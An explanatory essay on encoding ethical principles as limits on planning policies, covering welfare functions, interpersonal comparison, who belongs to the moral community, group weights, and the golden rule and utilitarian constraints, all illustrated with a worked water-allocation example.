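# Ethical principles that weigh the interests of groups in formal models of decision

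## Decisions that affect several people: the basic model

A principle for weighing interests is a rule for choosing when an option helps some people and harms others. The best-known example is utilitarianism, which favours the greatest total well-being. Moral philosophers have debated it and its rivals for centuries, and two groups of researchers have since expressed such rules mathematically. Welfare economists represent an outcome as a list of numbers, one for each person's well-being, and look for a formula that ranks the lists. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel, 2021) traces this method to Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson in the 1930s and 1940s, and to later work by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. Computer scientists study machines that plan their own actions, such as self-driving cars, and build the moral rule into the planning problem. Both groups start with a model of the decision and a number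 for how each affected person fares, and both must consider whether one person's number can be compared with another's.

### The Markov decision process

The usual model for decisions that unfold step by step under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, build theirs from these parts, for which a driver on the way home can serve as an illustration:

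- A set of states S, each a description of how things stand: the junction the driver has reached and the traffic there.
- A set of actions A: turn left, or go straight on.
- Transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′: going straight on ends in a queue one time in five.
- Rewards R(s, a, s′), a number for each such step: minus one for every minute on the road.
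- A starting distribution d, the chance of beginning in each state: the driver usually sets out from the office, sometimes from the gym.
- A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards the later they arrive: a free evening next month counts for less than one tonight.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the driver got there.

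A policy π assigns an action to every state. "Take the bridge unless it is jammed" is a policy for one junction. Each policy has a value function V, which gives the expected total of discounted rewards from each state onward. For the driver, ignoring the discount, this is minus the average number of minutes left in the trip. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at each of three steps has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

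The best policy has a value function that satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over chance, under the action that makes this average highest. A planner who knows the value of every later state can therefore choose the current action without listing every possible future.

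### From one value to a list of values

The model so far refers only to the agent. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a delivery company whose learning agent maximises the total number of completed deliveries, which does not show how service is distributed among locations. Deliveries increase, but service to some locations gets worse because the agent earns reward more easily from clusters of closely spaced addresses. When the engineers raise the reward for the neglected locations, the agent neglects others instead.

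Their remedy is to make the reward a list with one entry per customer. The value of a policy is then also a list, and each entry is an ordinary expected discounted total. Nashed and colleagues achieve something similar by giving each member of the moral community (the individuals whose interests the decision-maker must take into account) a separate set of states and a separate value function, while leaving the agent's own reward unchanged. In both versions, one agent decides and the others are only affected by its decisions, so the problem is simpler than a game in which everyone plans at once.

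Each entry in the list is a welfare number, which measures how well one person fares under the policy. Anyone who judges a policy by this list alone accepts what economists call welfarism. Moulin acknowledges in *Cardinal Welfarism* that this view treats a person as a machine that produces utility and gives no moral weight of its own to the process by which an outcome came about. A broken promise, for example, matters only if it lowers someone's welfare. Nebel thinks the lists are useful even to people who reject welfarism, since welfare can matter without being the only thing that matters.

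### The water example

A small example is enough to compare the principles. A controller supplies water to three people in a valley and one person on a hill. The present supply is ending, and the controller must replace it with A, B or C.

| Option | Welfare of each of the three valley residents | Welfare of the hill resident | Controller's task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 4 |
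| C | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Present supply (ending) | 8 | 4 | – |

This is a very small MDP with one state that offers a choice. Each of the three actions leads with certainty to a final state, so a policy is simply a choice of A, B or C. The welfare list for A is (10, 10, 10, 1), for B (8, 8, 8, 3) and for C (6, 6, 6, 6). The task reward measures how well the controller does its own job, such as keeping pumping costs low, and is separate from the welfare of the four residents. A controller that maximized only the task reward would choose C, whatever the two welfare columns contained.

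The last row is the baseline for counting gains and losses, not an option. Under A, each valley resident gains 2 and the hill resident loses 3. Under B, the hill resident loses 1 and the valley residents neither gain nor lose. Under C, each valley resident loses 2 and the hill resident gains 2.

### Limits and rankings

A principle can use the welfare list as a limit. In the scheme of Nashed and colleagues, a principle ρ is a yes-or-no test on policies, and the agent maximises its own value V subject to ρ(π) being true. The task still sets the goal, and the principle rules out some ways of reaching it. For example, a rule that nobody may end up below 2 would forbid A, and the controller would then choose C over B because C has the higher task reward. A floor of 7 would forbid all three options.

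The alternative is a welfare function, a formula that turns the whole list into one number, so that the agent can pick the policy with the highest number. The choice of formula can change which policy the agent picks. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that gives two users 10 and 0 with one that gives them 4 each. The first policy ranks higher if the values are added (10 to 8), but the second ranks higher if they are multiplied (16 to 0). When policies are ranked only by welfare, the controller's task reward has no effect unless the designer puts the controller on the list or uses its reward to break ties.

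Nashed and colleagues reject adding a bonus for good conduct to the task reward and maximising the total, because a system that mixes the two kinds of reward cannot guarantee compliance. Whatever the size of the bonus, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. Under a strict limit, no gain on the task can outweigh a violation. However, this guarantee holds only within the model, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still do harm if somebody's welfare numbers are wrong.

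The two uses are closely related, because a designer can turn any ranking into a limit. The designer permits every policy whose score is within a fixed distance of the best, then selects the one among them with the highest task reward.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Under option C, the valley residents and the hill resident all have a 6. Whether they are equally well off depends on what the numbers measure, and some principles require more information about this than others.

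The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several kinds of welfare comparison. A level comparison compares one person's welfare with another's. Under A, for example, the hill resident is worse off than anyone in the valley. A unit comparison compares one person's gain or loss with another's. A move from A to C, for example, gives the hill resident 5 and takes 4 from each valley resident. A zero comparison places a person above or below a fixed point, such as a life only just worth living.

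Economists work out which of these comparisons a set of numbers supports by asking how far the numbers could be changed without losing information. They do so because, as Nebel explains, a ranking that depended on the choice of scale would be like being willing to run a distance when it is measured in miles but not when it is measured in kilometres. Suppose the hill resident's numbers record only her order of preference. Then 1, 3 and 6 could be replaced by 20, 30 and 60, and she would appear better off than the valley under every option. A rule whose ranking changes as a result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

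| Rule | What it must be able to compare | Changes to the numbers that leave its ranking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin: make the worst-off person as well off as possible | Levels | Any order-preserving formula, the same for everyone |
| Sum: add up everyone's welfare | Gains and losses | One multiplier for everyone, and a separate constant added for each person |
| Nash product: multiply everyone's welfare | Each person's distance from a true zero | A separate multiplier for each person, no constants |
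| Sum of square roots, which favours the worse off | Levels, gains and zero on one scale | One multiplier for everyone, no constants |

If welfare cannot be compared between people, no rule for ranking three or more options can meet all the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem, in the form that Sen gave it. The rule must give a complete and consistent ranking whatever the welfare numbers are, follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by people's welfare in those two, and not simply copy one person's preferences. Measuring each person's own gains more precisely does not help, as Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, because comparing the sizes of a person's gains takes at least three options and the rule may consider only two at a time.

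Once some comparison is possible, the kind of comparison largely determines the rule. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) required that the ranking of two options respect unanimity, depend only on those two options and ignore people's names. If gains are comparable and levels are not, the sum is the only rule that meets these requirements. If levels are comparable and gains are not, the only rule that meets them and two further conditions is leximin, which is maximin with ties broken by the next worst off, and so on. The further conditions are that people who are indifferent have no influence and that the rule is not leximin reversed to favour the best off. The sum also meets both conditions, so the disagreement between the two rules comes entirely from the information each may use. On these premises, someone who doubts that one person's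 gain can be measured against another's loss cannot use the sum.

The result does not settle which rule is right when welfare levels and gains can both be compared, and d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that anyone who allows one comparison would naturally allow the other. Roberts adds that even both comparisons together omit information people care about. Adding the same amount to everyone's welfare changes neither comparison, so the rule must rank options the same way whether a society is in abject poverty or has unlimited riches. The rule also cannot become more sensitive to inequality as inequality grows. If (10, 10) is as good as (8, 14), it must also be as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18).

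A meaningful zero removes some of this blindness. The Nash product needs one because adding ten to each of the hill resident's numbers may change the order of the options. Multiplying those numbers by ten only multiplies every option's product by ten, which leaves the order unchanged, so no common unit is needed. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, therefore assume an origin, an alternative that is among the worst for everybody. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* shows that, on positive numbers with a true zero, products (possibly with a different power for each person) are the only continuous rankings that always count it as an improvement when someone gains and nobody loses. If negative numbers are allowed, no such ranking exists.

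If the zero is set at the worst level on offer, adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse the decision. In Nebel's example, Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and one can give each of them 1 unit or give Bob alone 3. The lists are then (1, 1) and (0, 3), and both the product and the sum of square roots favour helping both people. If a third option would make each of them worse off by 100, the zero moves down by 100. The lists become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and both rules favour helping Bob alone.

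How much comparison between people is realistic depends on the problem. Moulin points out that the distance from a person's home to a public facility is objective, and the amount of a vitamin someone needs is largely so, but a taste for a certain piece of cake has no common scale. For planning problems, Nashed and colleagues suggest rescaling each person's values and stating any allowance as a proportion, because a fixed allowance such as "no one may lose more than 2" means little when people's value functions are on different scales.

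Putting the residents' utilities on a common scale is already a moral choice. If the controller sets each resident's worst option to 0 and best to 1, then in a move from A to C each valley resident loses exactly as much as the hill resident gains, whereas the original numbers were a loss of 4 and a gain of 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to treating everyone's most preferred outcome as equal, because doing so puts a modest person who is content with cheap food on a level with someone who is satisfied only by caviar.

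Comparisons of well-being can be partial, holding for some pairs of people and remaining open for others. One might be sure that the hill resident at 1 is worse off than a valley resident at 10, but unsure who is worse off when both are at 6. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) works with partial comparisons and finds that even very weak assumptions can narrow the choice to relatively few options.

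This doubt does not arise in the water example, because its numbers are stipulated. All four residents' welfare is on one scale, where zero means no usable water, so every rule in the table above applies to the example.

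## Who counts: the moral community and its groups

Before a rule can rank welfare lists, somebody has to decide whose welfare to include. Suppose the water controller's designer forgets the hill resident, or thinks that she does not count. For the three valley residents, A gives (10, 10, 10), B gives (8, 8, 8) and C gives (6, 6, 6). Everyone left on the list does best under A, so the sum, the product, maximin and any other welfare function that rises when everybody gains will pick A. The hill resident's welfare then falls from 4 to 1, and a more egalitarian formula would not help her because it would still leave her welfare out.

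Philosophers call membership of the moral community moral status, moral standing or moral considerability. Under a standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A controller might keep water running to the hill only because complaints are expensive to handle. The hill resident would then have water but not moral status, and she could lose the water once complaints became cheap to handle. Kant similarly argued against cruelty to animals on the ground that cruel habits may carry over to the treatment of people.

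In *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster distinguished whether a being deserves any moral consideration from how much it deserves. Most people would save a human before a rabbit, but this does not necessarily show that the rabbit has a lower status. On some views, death is a smaller loss for the rabbit, which would explain the choice even if both had the same status. In a welfare list, the rabbit would then have an entry like anyone else's, but its death would lower that entry by less.

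### Rival criteria for membership

Utilitarians usually count any being that is sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain. They argue that a given amount of suffering is equally bad whoever suffers it, so neither species nor intelligence is a reason to leave it out of the total. Sentience also covers infants and people with severe cognitive impairments. The view has difficulty with a choice between a dog and an infant who will die of a disease before developing any sophisticated capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the interests at stake are similar, so counting equal interests equally cannot explain why most people would put the infant first. Some defenders of the view accept this. They still have to compare well-being across species, which is harder than comparing it between people.

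Kant based moral status on autonomy, the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning. Others may not use a being with this capacity merely as a means, which helps explain why it is wrong to kill one person to save several. The criterion does not favour humans for being human, since an intelligent Martian would meet it. Infants do not meet it, though, so philosophers have tried to amend it in two ways.

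The first repair counts anyone with the potential to become rational. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no claim to command the army. The second counts anyone who belongs to a species whose normal members are rational. Jeff McMahan objected by imagining that chimpanzees with enhanced minds eventually outnumber ordinary ones. The norm for the species would then change, and an ordinary chimpanzee would gain a higher status without having changed itself.

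Contractarians derive moral rules from an agreement that self-interested individuals would make because each expects to gain from it. This approach is attractive because it gives even someone who starts with no moral beliefs a reason to comply. Critics often object that it must exclude anyone who cannot make an agreement. Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, thinks this objection is mistaken, because the agreement is hypothetical and one can ask what an infant or a comatose patient would accept if able to choose.

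According to Eggers, power limits membership. The parties have a reason to include a being only if it can harm them or offer them something they could not easily get otherwise. The valley residents have a reason to bargain with the hill resident if she owns the spring that feeds the valley, but not if she owns nothing and threatens nobody, even though she needs water just as much in both cases. A horse that behaves well towards the people who feed it might qualify, while a severely disabled person might not.

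Contractarians have replied that parents would refuse any agreement that left their children unprotected. Their refusal would protect the children, but it is doubtful that it would do so for the children's own sake. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, defends a more inclusive reading, on which the theory can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects and decent treatment for many animals.

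T. M. Scanlon's version of contract theory replaces self-interested bargaining with a search for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism on animals*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, argues that this version also leaves animals out of the moral community, because the parties are rational agents who may not rely on prior moral beliefs about what animals are owed.

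Some philosophers extend the moral community beyond sentient beings. Goodpaster thought that being alive was enough to count morally. In 1973, Richard Routley described a last man whose final act is to destroy mountains and salt marshes that no conscious being would ever have enjoyed again. Many people feel that he does something wrong, which is hard to explain if only beings that can feel or reason count. In *The Moral Standing of Natural Objects*, Brennan (1984) argues that even nonliving things should have a significant moral status. He reasons that nobody designed natural things to serve a purpose, so we should not treat them as mere instruments; *Extract 1* (2011) summarises this argument for students.

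These wider views run into difficulty when members' interests conflict, as they constantly will. If every living thing has equal status, status gives no basis for deciding whether the valley's crops or the river's reeds get the water. A formal model adds another problem, because someone must assign a number to how well the river is faring. A biologist could supply one for the fish, but it is less clear what it would mean for a rock to fare well.

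None of these criteria matches all the judgments people commonly make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no existing account fully explains why all infants and cognitively impaired people should have the highest moral status while most animals do not. The designer of a planning system therefore has to choose a moral community without an agreed theory to justify the choice.

### The community inside the model

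Nashed and colleagues leave open the criterion for who counts and define what a system needs once someone has chosen one. They call an agent that obeys a moral principle an ethically compliant autonomous system (ECAS). Its moral community is a set I = {1, 2, …, N} of agents that have moral considerability with respect to the system's operation. They use "agents" in the definition but prefer "entities" in their discussion, because they take the arguments for counting inanimate things seriously.

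The community is a fact about who matters. The community model is what the designer puts into the machine:

M = {(S₁, V₁), (S₂, V₂), …}

Each pair consists of one member's set of states Sᵢ and value function Vᵢ. The pairs cover a subset Î of the community, possibly all of it. How much they cover determines the type of agent:

- An inclusive agent has a model of every member, so Î = I. For the water controller this means four pairs.
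- A selective agent has a model of some members only. The designer accepts that all four residents count but models just the three in the valley.
- An exclusive agent has no community model. It might follow a rule such as "never close a main valve for more than six hours".

An agent is "inclusive" relative to the community its designer chose, and the definitions include no test of whether that choice was right. If a designer defines the community as the three valley residents and models all three, the agent is inclusive even though it ignores the residents of the hill.

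A second classification concerns what the agent can work out about each member. A state-aware controller has a record of the possible states of the hill resident's tank, such as full, half full or nearly empty. A value-aware controller also has a number for how well she fares in each state. A transition-aware controller has a model of how its own actions change her state, so it can calculate that option A will leave the tank nearly empty.

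Value-aware and transition-aware agents must both be state-aware, since values and transitions are attached to states. But an agent can be value-aware without being transition-aware. Such an agent would assign a low value to an empty tank and be unable to predict that A empties it.

To make an agent transition-aware, the designer supplies two functions for each member. A correspondence function gives the probability that the member is in a particular state, given the agent's own state. An impact function gives the probability that a step by the agent moves the member from one state to another. For example, if the controller is already running the pumps at full power, the correspondence function might give a high probability that the hill tank is low. The impact function might then give the probability that another hour of pumping to the valley empties the tank.

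Nashed and colleagues see a legal use for this information. After an accident, investigators could inspect the transition model to establish whether the system had full information about the possible consequences of its action, much as courts ask what a person knew.

The most accurate approach would plan for all the agents jointly, with each member's reactions included. It is usually far too expensive to compute.

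### Communities that a list of duties implies

An exclusive agent still has a moral community, because its rules protect some individuals and not others. For example, a duty to tell the truth applies only to beings that can communicate, so it excludes animals without anyone having to decide that they do not count.

Nashed and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a duty to stay in its lane, which protects the driver, the passengers and other motorists. By itself, the duty may not reflect the interests of cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers, loading vehicles or emergency vehicles. The car can pass within a few centimetres of a cyclist near the edge of the lane and still comply fully, whereas giving the cyclist more room might mean crossing the line, which the duty forbids. The car has a policy towards cyclists even if its designer never thought about them.

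Adding a duty to keep a safe distance from cyclists would solve this case, but someone has to notice the gap first. A list of duties doesn't separately list the groups whose interests count, so an omitted group is easy to miss. The same problem arises with a water controller that has a duty to keep the valley tanks half full. Its designer might regard this as a rule about tanks, but in practice it also favours the people who rely on those tanks.

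Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that implicit communities are not always worse than explicit ones. A duty such as "do not hit anything" protects people no designer would have thought to list.

### The case for naming the members

The argument for making moral communities explicit starts from the premise that every system with ethical reasoning has one, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If that is right, designers who leave the community out of the model are still choosing one, and their choice is harder to inspect.

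Another premise is that individual models make the constraints more accurate. One resident may have a storage tank and manage for a day without supply, while her neighbour has none. Unlike a uniform rule, separate models can reflect this difference. The premise holds only if the individual models are good, since a detailed but mistaken model of the hill resident could leave her worse off than a simple guaranteed minimum would.

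Nashed and colleagues also claim that developers are less likely to forget people whom they must represent one by one, and that modelling every stakeholder exposes hidden assumptions. Both claims are plausible, but the paper reports no study of developers to support them. Its driving example includes only other motorists, for simplicity, although the paper says that a reasonable community would also include cyclists, pedestrians and others. Readers can see this omission at once because the community is explicit. The best argument for modelling each stakeholder explicitly is probably that it lets other people find mistakes, even if it does not prevent them.

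Engineers must model other people's lives as well as their machine's task, which takes considerable work, and what they leave out can matter more than the algorithm. Nashed and colleagues describe a meal planner that optimises nutrition but omits allergies, religious rules, taste, price and whether the user also has to feed dependents, so the best plan within its model may be one the user cannot eat.

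An explicit model also requires more computation, especially for transition-aware agents. If the agent and one member have 100 states each, the impact function for that member covers 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 combinations, or 100 million, and every further member needs another such function. If most of the probabilities are zero, the program can skip much of the work. In experiments with four members and about 100 states each, Nashed and colleagues generated policies in under a second. For larger problems, a designer may have to shrink the community or simplify its members, which reduces the accuracy that justified the explicit model.

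The designer also needs local knowledge. A water engineer from elsewhere may not know that someone lives on the hill, or that she shares her supply with a neighbour's goats. Nashed and colleagues argue that developers will often have to rely on members of the affected communities to identify the stakeholders, and then talk with those stakeholders to learn what they value. They reject crowdsourcing as a substitute because even a very large survey such as the Moral Machine, which collected judgments about dilemmas for self-driving cars, is not specific enough to a particular application.

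Given these costs, they accept approximate models and implicit communities on the condition that designers communicate the assumptions and shortcomings clearly.

### Persons or groups

The welfare lists for the water example have one entry per person. A designer can instead use one entry per group, either because the available data describe groups or because the designer is concerned with how groups fare. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cousins (2021) takes this approach to systems such as facial recognition, which are less accurate for some groups than for others. In his example of utilitarian welfare, a group's entry is the average utility of its members. The groups' weights add up to 1, and each is nonzero so that the formula includes every part of the population.

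With the valley and the hill as the two groups, the result depends on the weights:

| Option | Valley average | Hill average | Equal weights (½ and ½) | Weights by population (¾ and ¼) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 7.75 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.75 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Equal group weights favour C, while population weights favour A and give the same ranking as adding up all four people's welfare, where the totals are 31, 27 and 24. The decision changes from C to A when the valley's weight passes 5/9. C is chosen if the hill resident counts for more than 2.4 times as much as each valley resident, and equal group weights make her count for three times as much.

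Averages can also hide differences within a group. If A gave the valley residents 15, 15 and 0 instead of 10 each, the valley's average would still be 10. This makes no difference to the sum, but it matters for maximin. The worst-off person would be the valley resident at 0, but maximin applied to group averages would count the hill, at 1, as worst off. A designer who cares about the worst-off person therefore cannot safely use group averages unless the members of each group fare about equally well.

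The way groups are divided can also affect the choice. Suppose an official divides the valley into an eastern district with two residents and a western district with one. There are now three groups, and with equal weights A scores (10 + 10 + 1) / 3 = 7, against about 6.3 for B and 6 for C. The division switches the choice from C to A without changing anyone's water supply. Cousins gives this kind of case as a reason for allowing weights. If weights reflect population, dividing a group into parts that fare equally well leaves total welfare unchanged.

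### When unequal groups might deserve equal weight

Many people will find it unfair that the hill resident counts three times as much as someone in the valley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "threshold view" for the position that everyone who has the qualifying feature has the same status, however much of it they have. Equal status does not strictly require a particular formula, but it is hard to reconcile with a weight that depends on how many neighbours a person has.

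A scalar view, on which status increases with the relevant capacity, permits unequal weights. But it would also give more intelligent people a stronger right not to be killed, which most people reject, and it gives no reason to favour people who live on hills. Degrees of status are more plausible between people and animals. McMahan describes an arrangement in which beings with full status have protections that the overall good does not normally override, while other beings are treated in whatever way best serves the overall good, which includes their own welfare. In a planning model, the protections would be constraints on policy, and a welfare function would determine how to treat the other beings.

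The best defence of equal group weights is that sometimes the group itself holds the claim. If the valley and the hill were two villages with a treaty giving each an equal say over the water, the number of inhabitants would not matter. A strict welfarist could not accept this reason. People who give moral standing to whole ecosystems can similarly argue that a wetland counts as one member of the moral community, regardless of how many animals live in it.

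Equal weights are also useful for checking a service. Suppose a facial recognition system identifies 99% of faces correctly in a group that makes up 95% of users, and 60% in the remaining group. Its overall accuracy is about 97%, but the equally weighted average is 79.5%, low enough for engineers to notice a problem. This is a good reason to report the second figure, but it does not show that a mistake about a member of the small group matters nineteen times as much as a mistake about anyone else.

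A better survey would be a better remedy for poor data than equal weights. When the true population shares are unknown, Cousins allows a designer to estimate them from the frequencies in a sample. If the people conducting the survey rarely climbed the hill, the estimate of the hill's share would be too low. Equal weights might then happen to be closer to the truth, but they might just as easily be further from it.

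Concern for the worse off does not justify equal group weights either, because these weights favour people in small groups whether or not they are badly off. The two favour the same option in the water example, but they would conflict if a further option left each valley resident at 1 and gave the hill resident 12. The group averages would then be 1 and 12, and their equally weighted average of 6.5 exceeds C's 6. A controller using equal group weights would therefore leave three people almost without water so that one person could have twice as much welfare as under C.

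## Three principles written as limits on a policy

A designer who has listed the residents and estimated their welfare still has to decide how the controller should use that information. In 2021 Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, proposed keeping it apart from the task. Their ethically compliant autonomous system (ECAS) has three parts, written ⟨D, E, ρ⟩:

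- The decision-making model D describes the task. For the controller, it contains the options A, B and C with their task rewards of 3, 4 and 5.
- The ethical context E holds the information that the moral principle needs, such as the residents' welfare or a list of forbidden states.
- The moral principle ρ is a test that every policy either passes or fails.

The agent then solves one problem:

maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

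*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* expressed three ethical principles as limits on a policy: divine command theory, prima facie duties and virtue ethics. Divine command theory became a set of states the agent must never enter, and prima facie duties became a cap on the expected penalty for neglecting them. None of the three limits needed a model of the people affected.

Svegliato and colleagues objected to putting morality into the reward because a small change to a reward can cause a large change in behaviour, so developers cannot easily predict what a bonus for good conduct will do. In their user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and worked faster with the separate parts than when altering the decision-making model directly. These findings support this way of programming principles but do not help choose among them. Later work uses the same construction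 with other kinds of rule. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, looks for the policy that best accomplishes a mission among those that satisfy norms written in formal logic.

An ECAS is realizable if at least one policy passes its test, and unrealizable otherwise. If it is realizable, obeying the principle may still cost something, and the price of morality ψ measures that cost:

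ψ = max over states s of [V(π*, s) − V(π′, s)]

Here V(π, s) is the task value of policy π from state s, π* is the best policy without the limit, and π′ is the best policy that passes the test. Without a limit, the controller chooses C and gets a task value of 5. A principle that left only A would reduce this to 3, a loss of 2.

Nashed and colleagues chose the maximum over states because an average can hide a severe effect in a few states. If a principle delays a self-driving car by one minute at each of nineteen junctions and by twenty minutes at another, the average loss is about two minutes, but the price of morality is twenty. The price measures only the loss to the agent's task, not the principle's benefit to anyone else, so a high price is not by itself a reason to drop a principle.

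### Forecasting the effect on each person

The golden rule and act utilitarianism both depend on how an action affects other people, so the agent needs the two functions of a transition-aware agent. The correspondence function pᵢ(s, sᵢ) gives how likely person i is to be in state sᵢ when the agent is in state s. The impact function fᵢ(s, s′, sᵢ, sᵢ′) gives how likely that person is to move from sᵢ to sᵢ′ when the agent moves from s to s′.

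From these, Nashed and colleagues compute two numbers for each person. The current expected value is how well the person fares now, as far as the agent can tell:

V̂ᵢ(s) = Σ pᵢ(s, sᵢ) · Vᵢ(sᵢ), summed over the person's possible states sᵢ

The future expected value is how well the agent expects the person to fare after action a:

V̌ᵢ(s, a) = Σ pᵢ(s, sᵢ) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · Σ fᵢ(s, s′, sᵢ, sᵢ′) · Vᵢ(sᵢ′)

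The sums run over the person's possible current states, the states the action may lead the agent to, and the states the person may reach as a result. Suppose the hill resident's tank is worth 6 to her when full, 2 when low and 0 when empty, and the controller assigns equal probability to its being full or low. Her current expected value is ½ · 6 + ½ · 2 = 4. If option A leaves the tank low or empty with equal probability, whatever its level now, her future expected value is ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1. Option A therefore lowers her expected value by 3, from 4 to 1, the same values she has in the water example.

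The formula for future value leaves out what the person receives during the step. This makes no difference in the water example, but in other cases the comparison can show losses that nobody caused. If someone has three good days left, each worth 1, her future value falls from 3 to 2 once she has enjoyed the first. Comparing the two numbers gives a loss of 1 under every action. A designer could correct this by adding the day's reward to the future value.

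### The golden rule and act utilitarianism

The golden rule principle is:

ρ_G(π): V̂ᵢ(s) − V̌ᵢ(s, π(s)) ≤ τ, for every state s and every person i

The policy must never choose an action expected to lower anyone's value by more than τ. The tolerance τ is how far a policy may depart from what the principle strictly requires. If τ is 0, the policy may not choose any action expected to lower anyone's value.

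The act utilitarian principle is:

ρ_U(π): Σᵢ V̌ᵢ(s, π(s)) ≥ max over actions a of Σᵢ V̌ᵢ(s, a) − τ, for every state s

In every state, the policy must choose an action whose future value, summed over all members, is within a tolerance τ of the highest sum available. When τ is 0, only the actions with the highest sum are allowed.

The water example needs only the largest loss and the total for each option:

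| Option | Largest loss to any resident | Total welfare | Shortfall from the best total | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (hill resident) | 31 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 (hill resident) | 27 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 (each valley resident) | 24 | 7 | 5 |

The golden rule permits an option when its largest loss is no more than τ, and act utilitarianism does so when its shortfall is no more than τ. The controller then takes the permitted option with the highest task reward:

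| Tolerance τ | Choice under act utilitarianism | Choice under the golden rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 1 | A | No option passes |
| 1 to just under 2 | A | B |
| 2 to just under 4 | A | C |
| 4 to just under 7 | B | C |
| 7 or more | C | C |

At a tolerance of 1, the controller picks A under act utilitarianism, B under the golden rule, and C with no moral limit. The price of morality is 2 for act utilitarianism and 1 for the golden rule. The golden rule never leads to A, because it permits A only at a tolerance of 3 or more, which also permits B and C, and both have higher task rewards.

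The golden rule applies the tolerance to each person, while act utilitarianism applies it to the total. If ten times as many people lived in both places, with the same welfare each, the choice under act utilitarianism would switch from A to B at a tolerance of 40 and from B to C at 70. The golden rule's thresholds would still be 1 and 2. To keep the utilitarian limit equally strict, a designer must change the tolerance as the community grows.

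The golden rule has a practical advantage when the community changes. Nashed and colleagues point out that each person's test is independent of the others, so a designer can add or remove a model without affecting the others. If the designer had left out the hill resident, A and B would pass the golden rule even at a tolerance of 0, and the controller would choose B. Adding her creates objections to A and B but leaves the valley residents' objection to C unchanged. In a utilitarian total, by contrast, a new member's gains can outweigh an existing member's losses.

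### Whether any policy passes

Act utilitarianism is always realizable. Each state has a finite number of actions, so at least one has the highest total and falls within any tolerance of 0 or more. A policy that picks such an action in every state passes the test. These choices cannot conflict, because the members' value functions stay the same whatever the policy does elsewhere, so a choice in one state does not change the totals in another.

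The same argument fails for the golden rule, because the least harmful action may still harm someone too much. In the water example at a tolerance of 0.5, A and B both take too much from the hill resident, and C takes too much from each valley resident. This one case is enough to show that the golden rule can be unrealizable. More generally, the smallest tolerance at which some policy passes is

max over states s of [min over actions a of (max over people i of [V̂ᵢ(s) − V̌ᵢ(s, a)])]

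or 0 if that number is negative. To calculate it, take the largest loss under each action, find the action that makes this loss smallest, and repeat for every state. The state with the worst result sets the threshold. For the controller the largest losses are 3, 1 and 2, so the threshold is 1.

Nashed and colleagues regard this possibility of failure as a benefit. An unrealizable system gives its developers a reason to stop and reconsider the design, including whether a machine should make the decision at all. Act utilitarianism never provides that warning, since some option always has the highest total, even when every option is terrible. But the warning is useful only if it comes early. If the failure first appears on the day the present supply ends, and the controller does nothing, nobody will have water. Somebody must decide beforehand what happens in that case, since the golden rule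 formula doesn't specify it.

### The veil of ignorance

John Rawls used the veil of ignorance to ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Nashed and colleagues represent a person's circumstances by state factors, the separate variables that make up a state. A set of factors 𝒱 lies behind the veil, and two states count as equivalent, written s ~ sᵢ, when they agree on all the other factors. The principle is:

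ρ_V(π): if s ~ sᵢ, then |V(π, s) − Vᵢ(sᵢ)| ≤ τ, for every person i, every state s of the agent and every state sᵢ of that person

If the agent and another person are in the same situation except for the veiled factors, their values must differ by at most τ. When a driver merges into another lane, for example, the veil might cover who has the right of way.

The principle doesn't fit the water controller as described, because the controller has no home or water tank and its task reward doesn't measure welfare. Suppose instead that it works for a fifth household in the valley and that its task value is that household's welfare. Each state has two factors, the tank's level and its location, and the veil covers the location. With a full tank, the household has a value of 10 under the controller's best policy and 7 under a more modest one. A hill neighbour with a full tank has a value of 6. At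 a tolerance of 1, the best policy fails because the difference is 4, and the modest policy passes because the difference is 1.

The formula contains no impact function, so it doesn't matter whether the modest policy sends any water uphill. The neighbour's value is fixed at 6, so the agent can close the gap only by changing its own value. The agent would also pass if it poured the household's extra water away.

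### Solving the problem with a linear program

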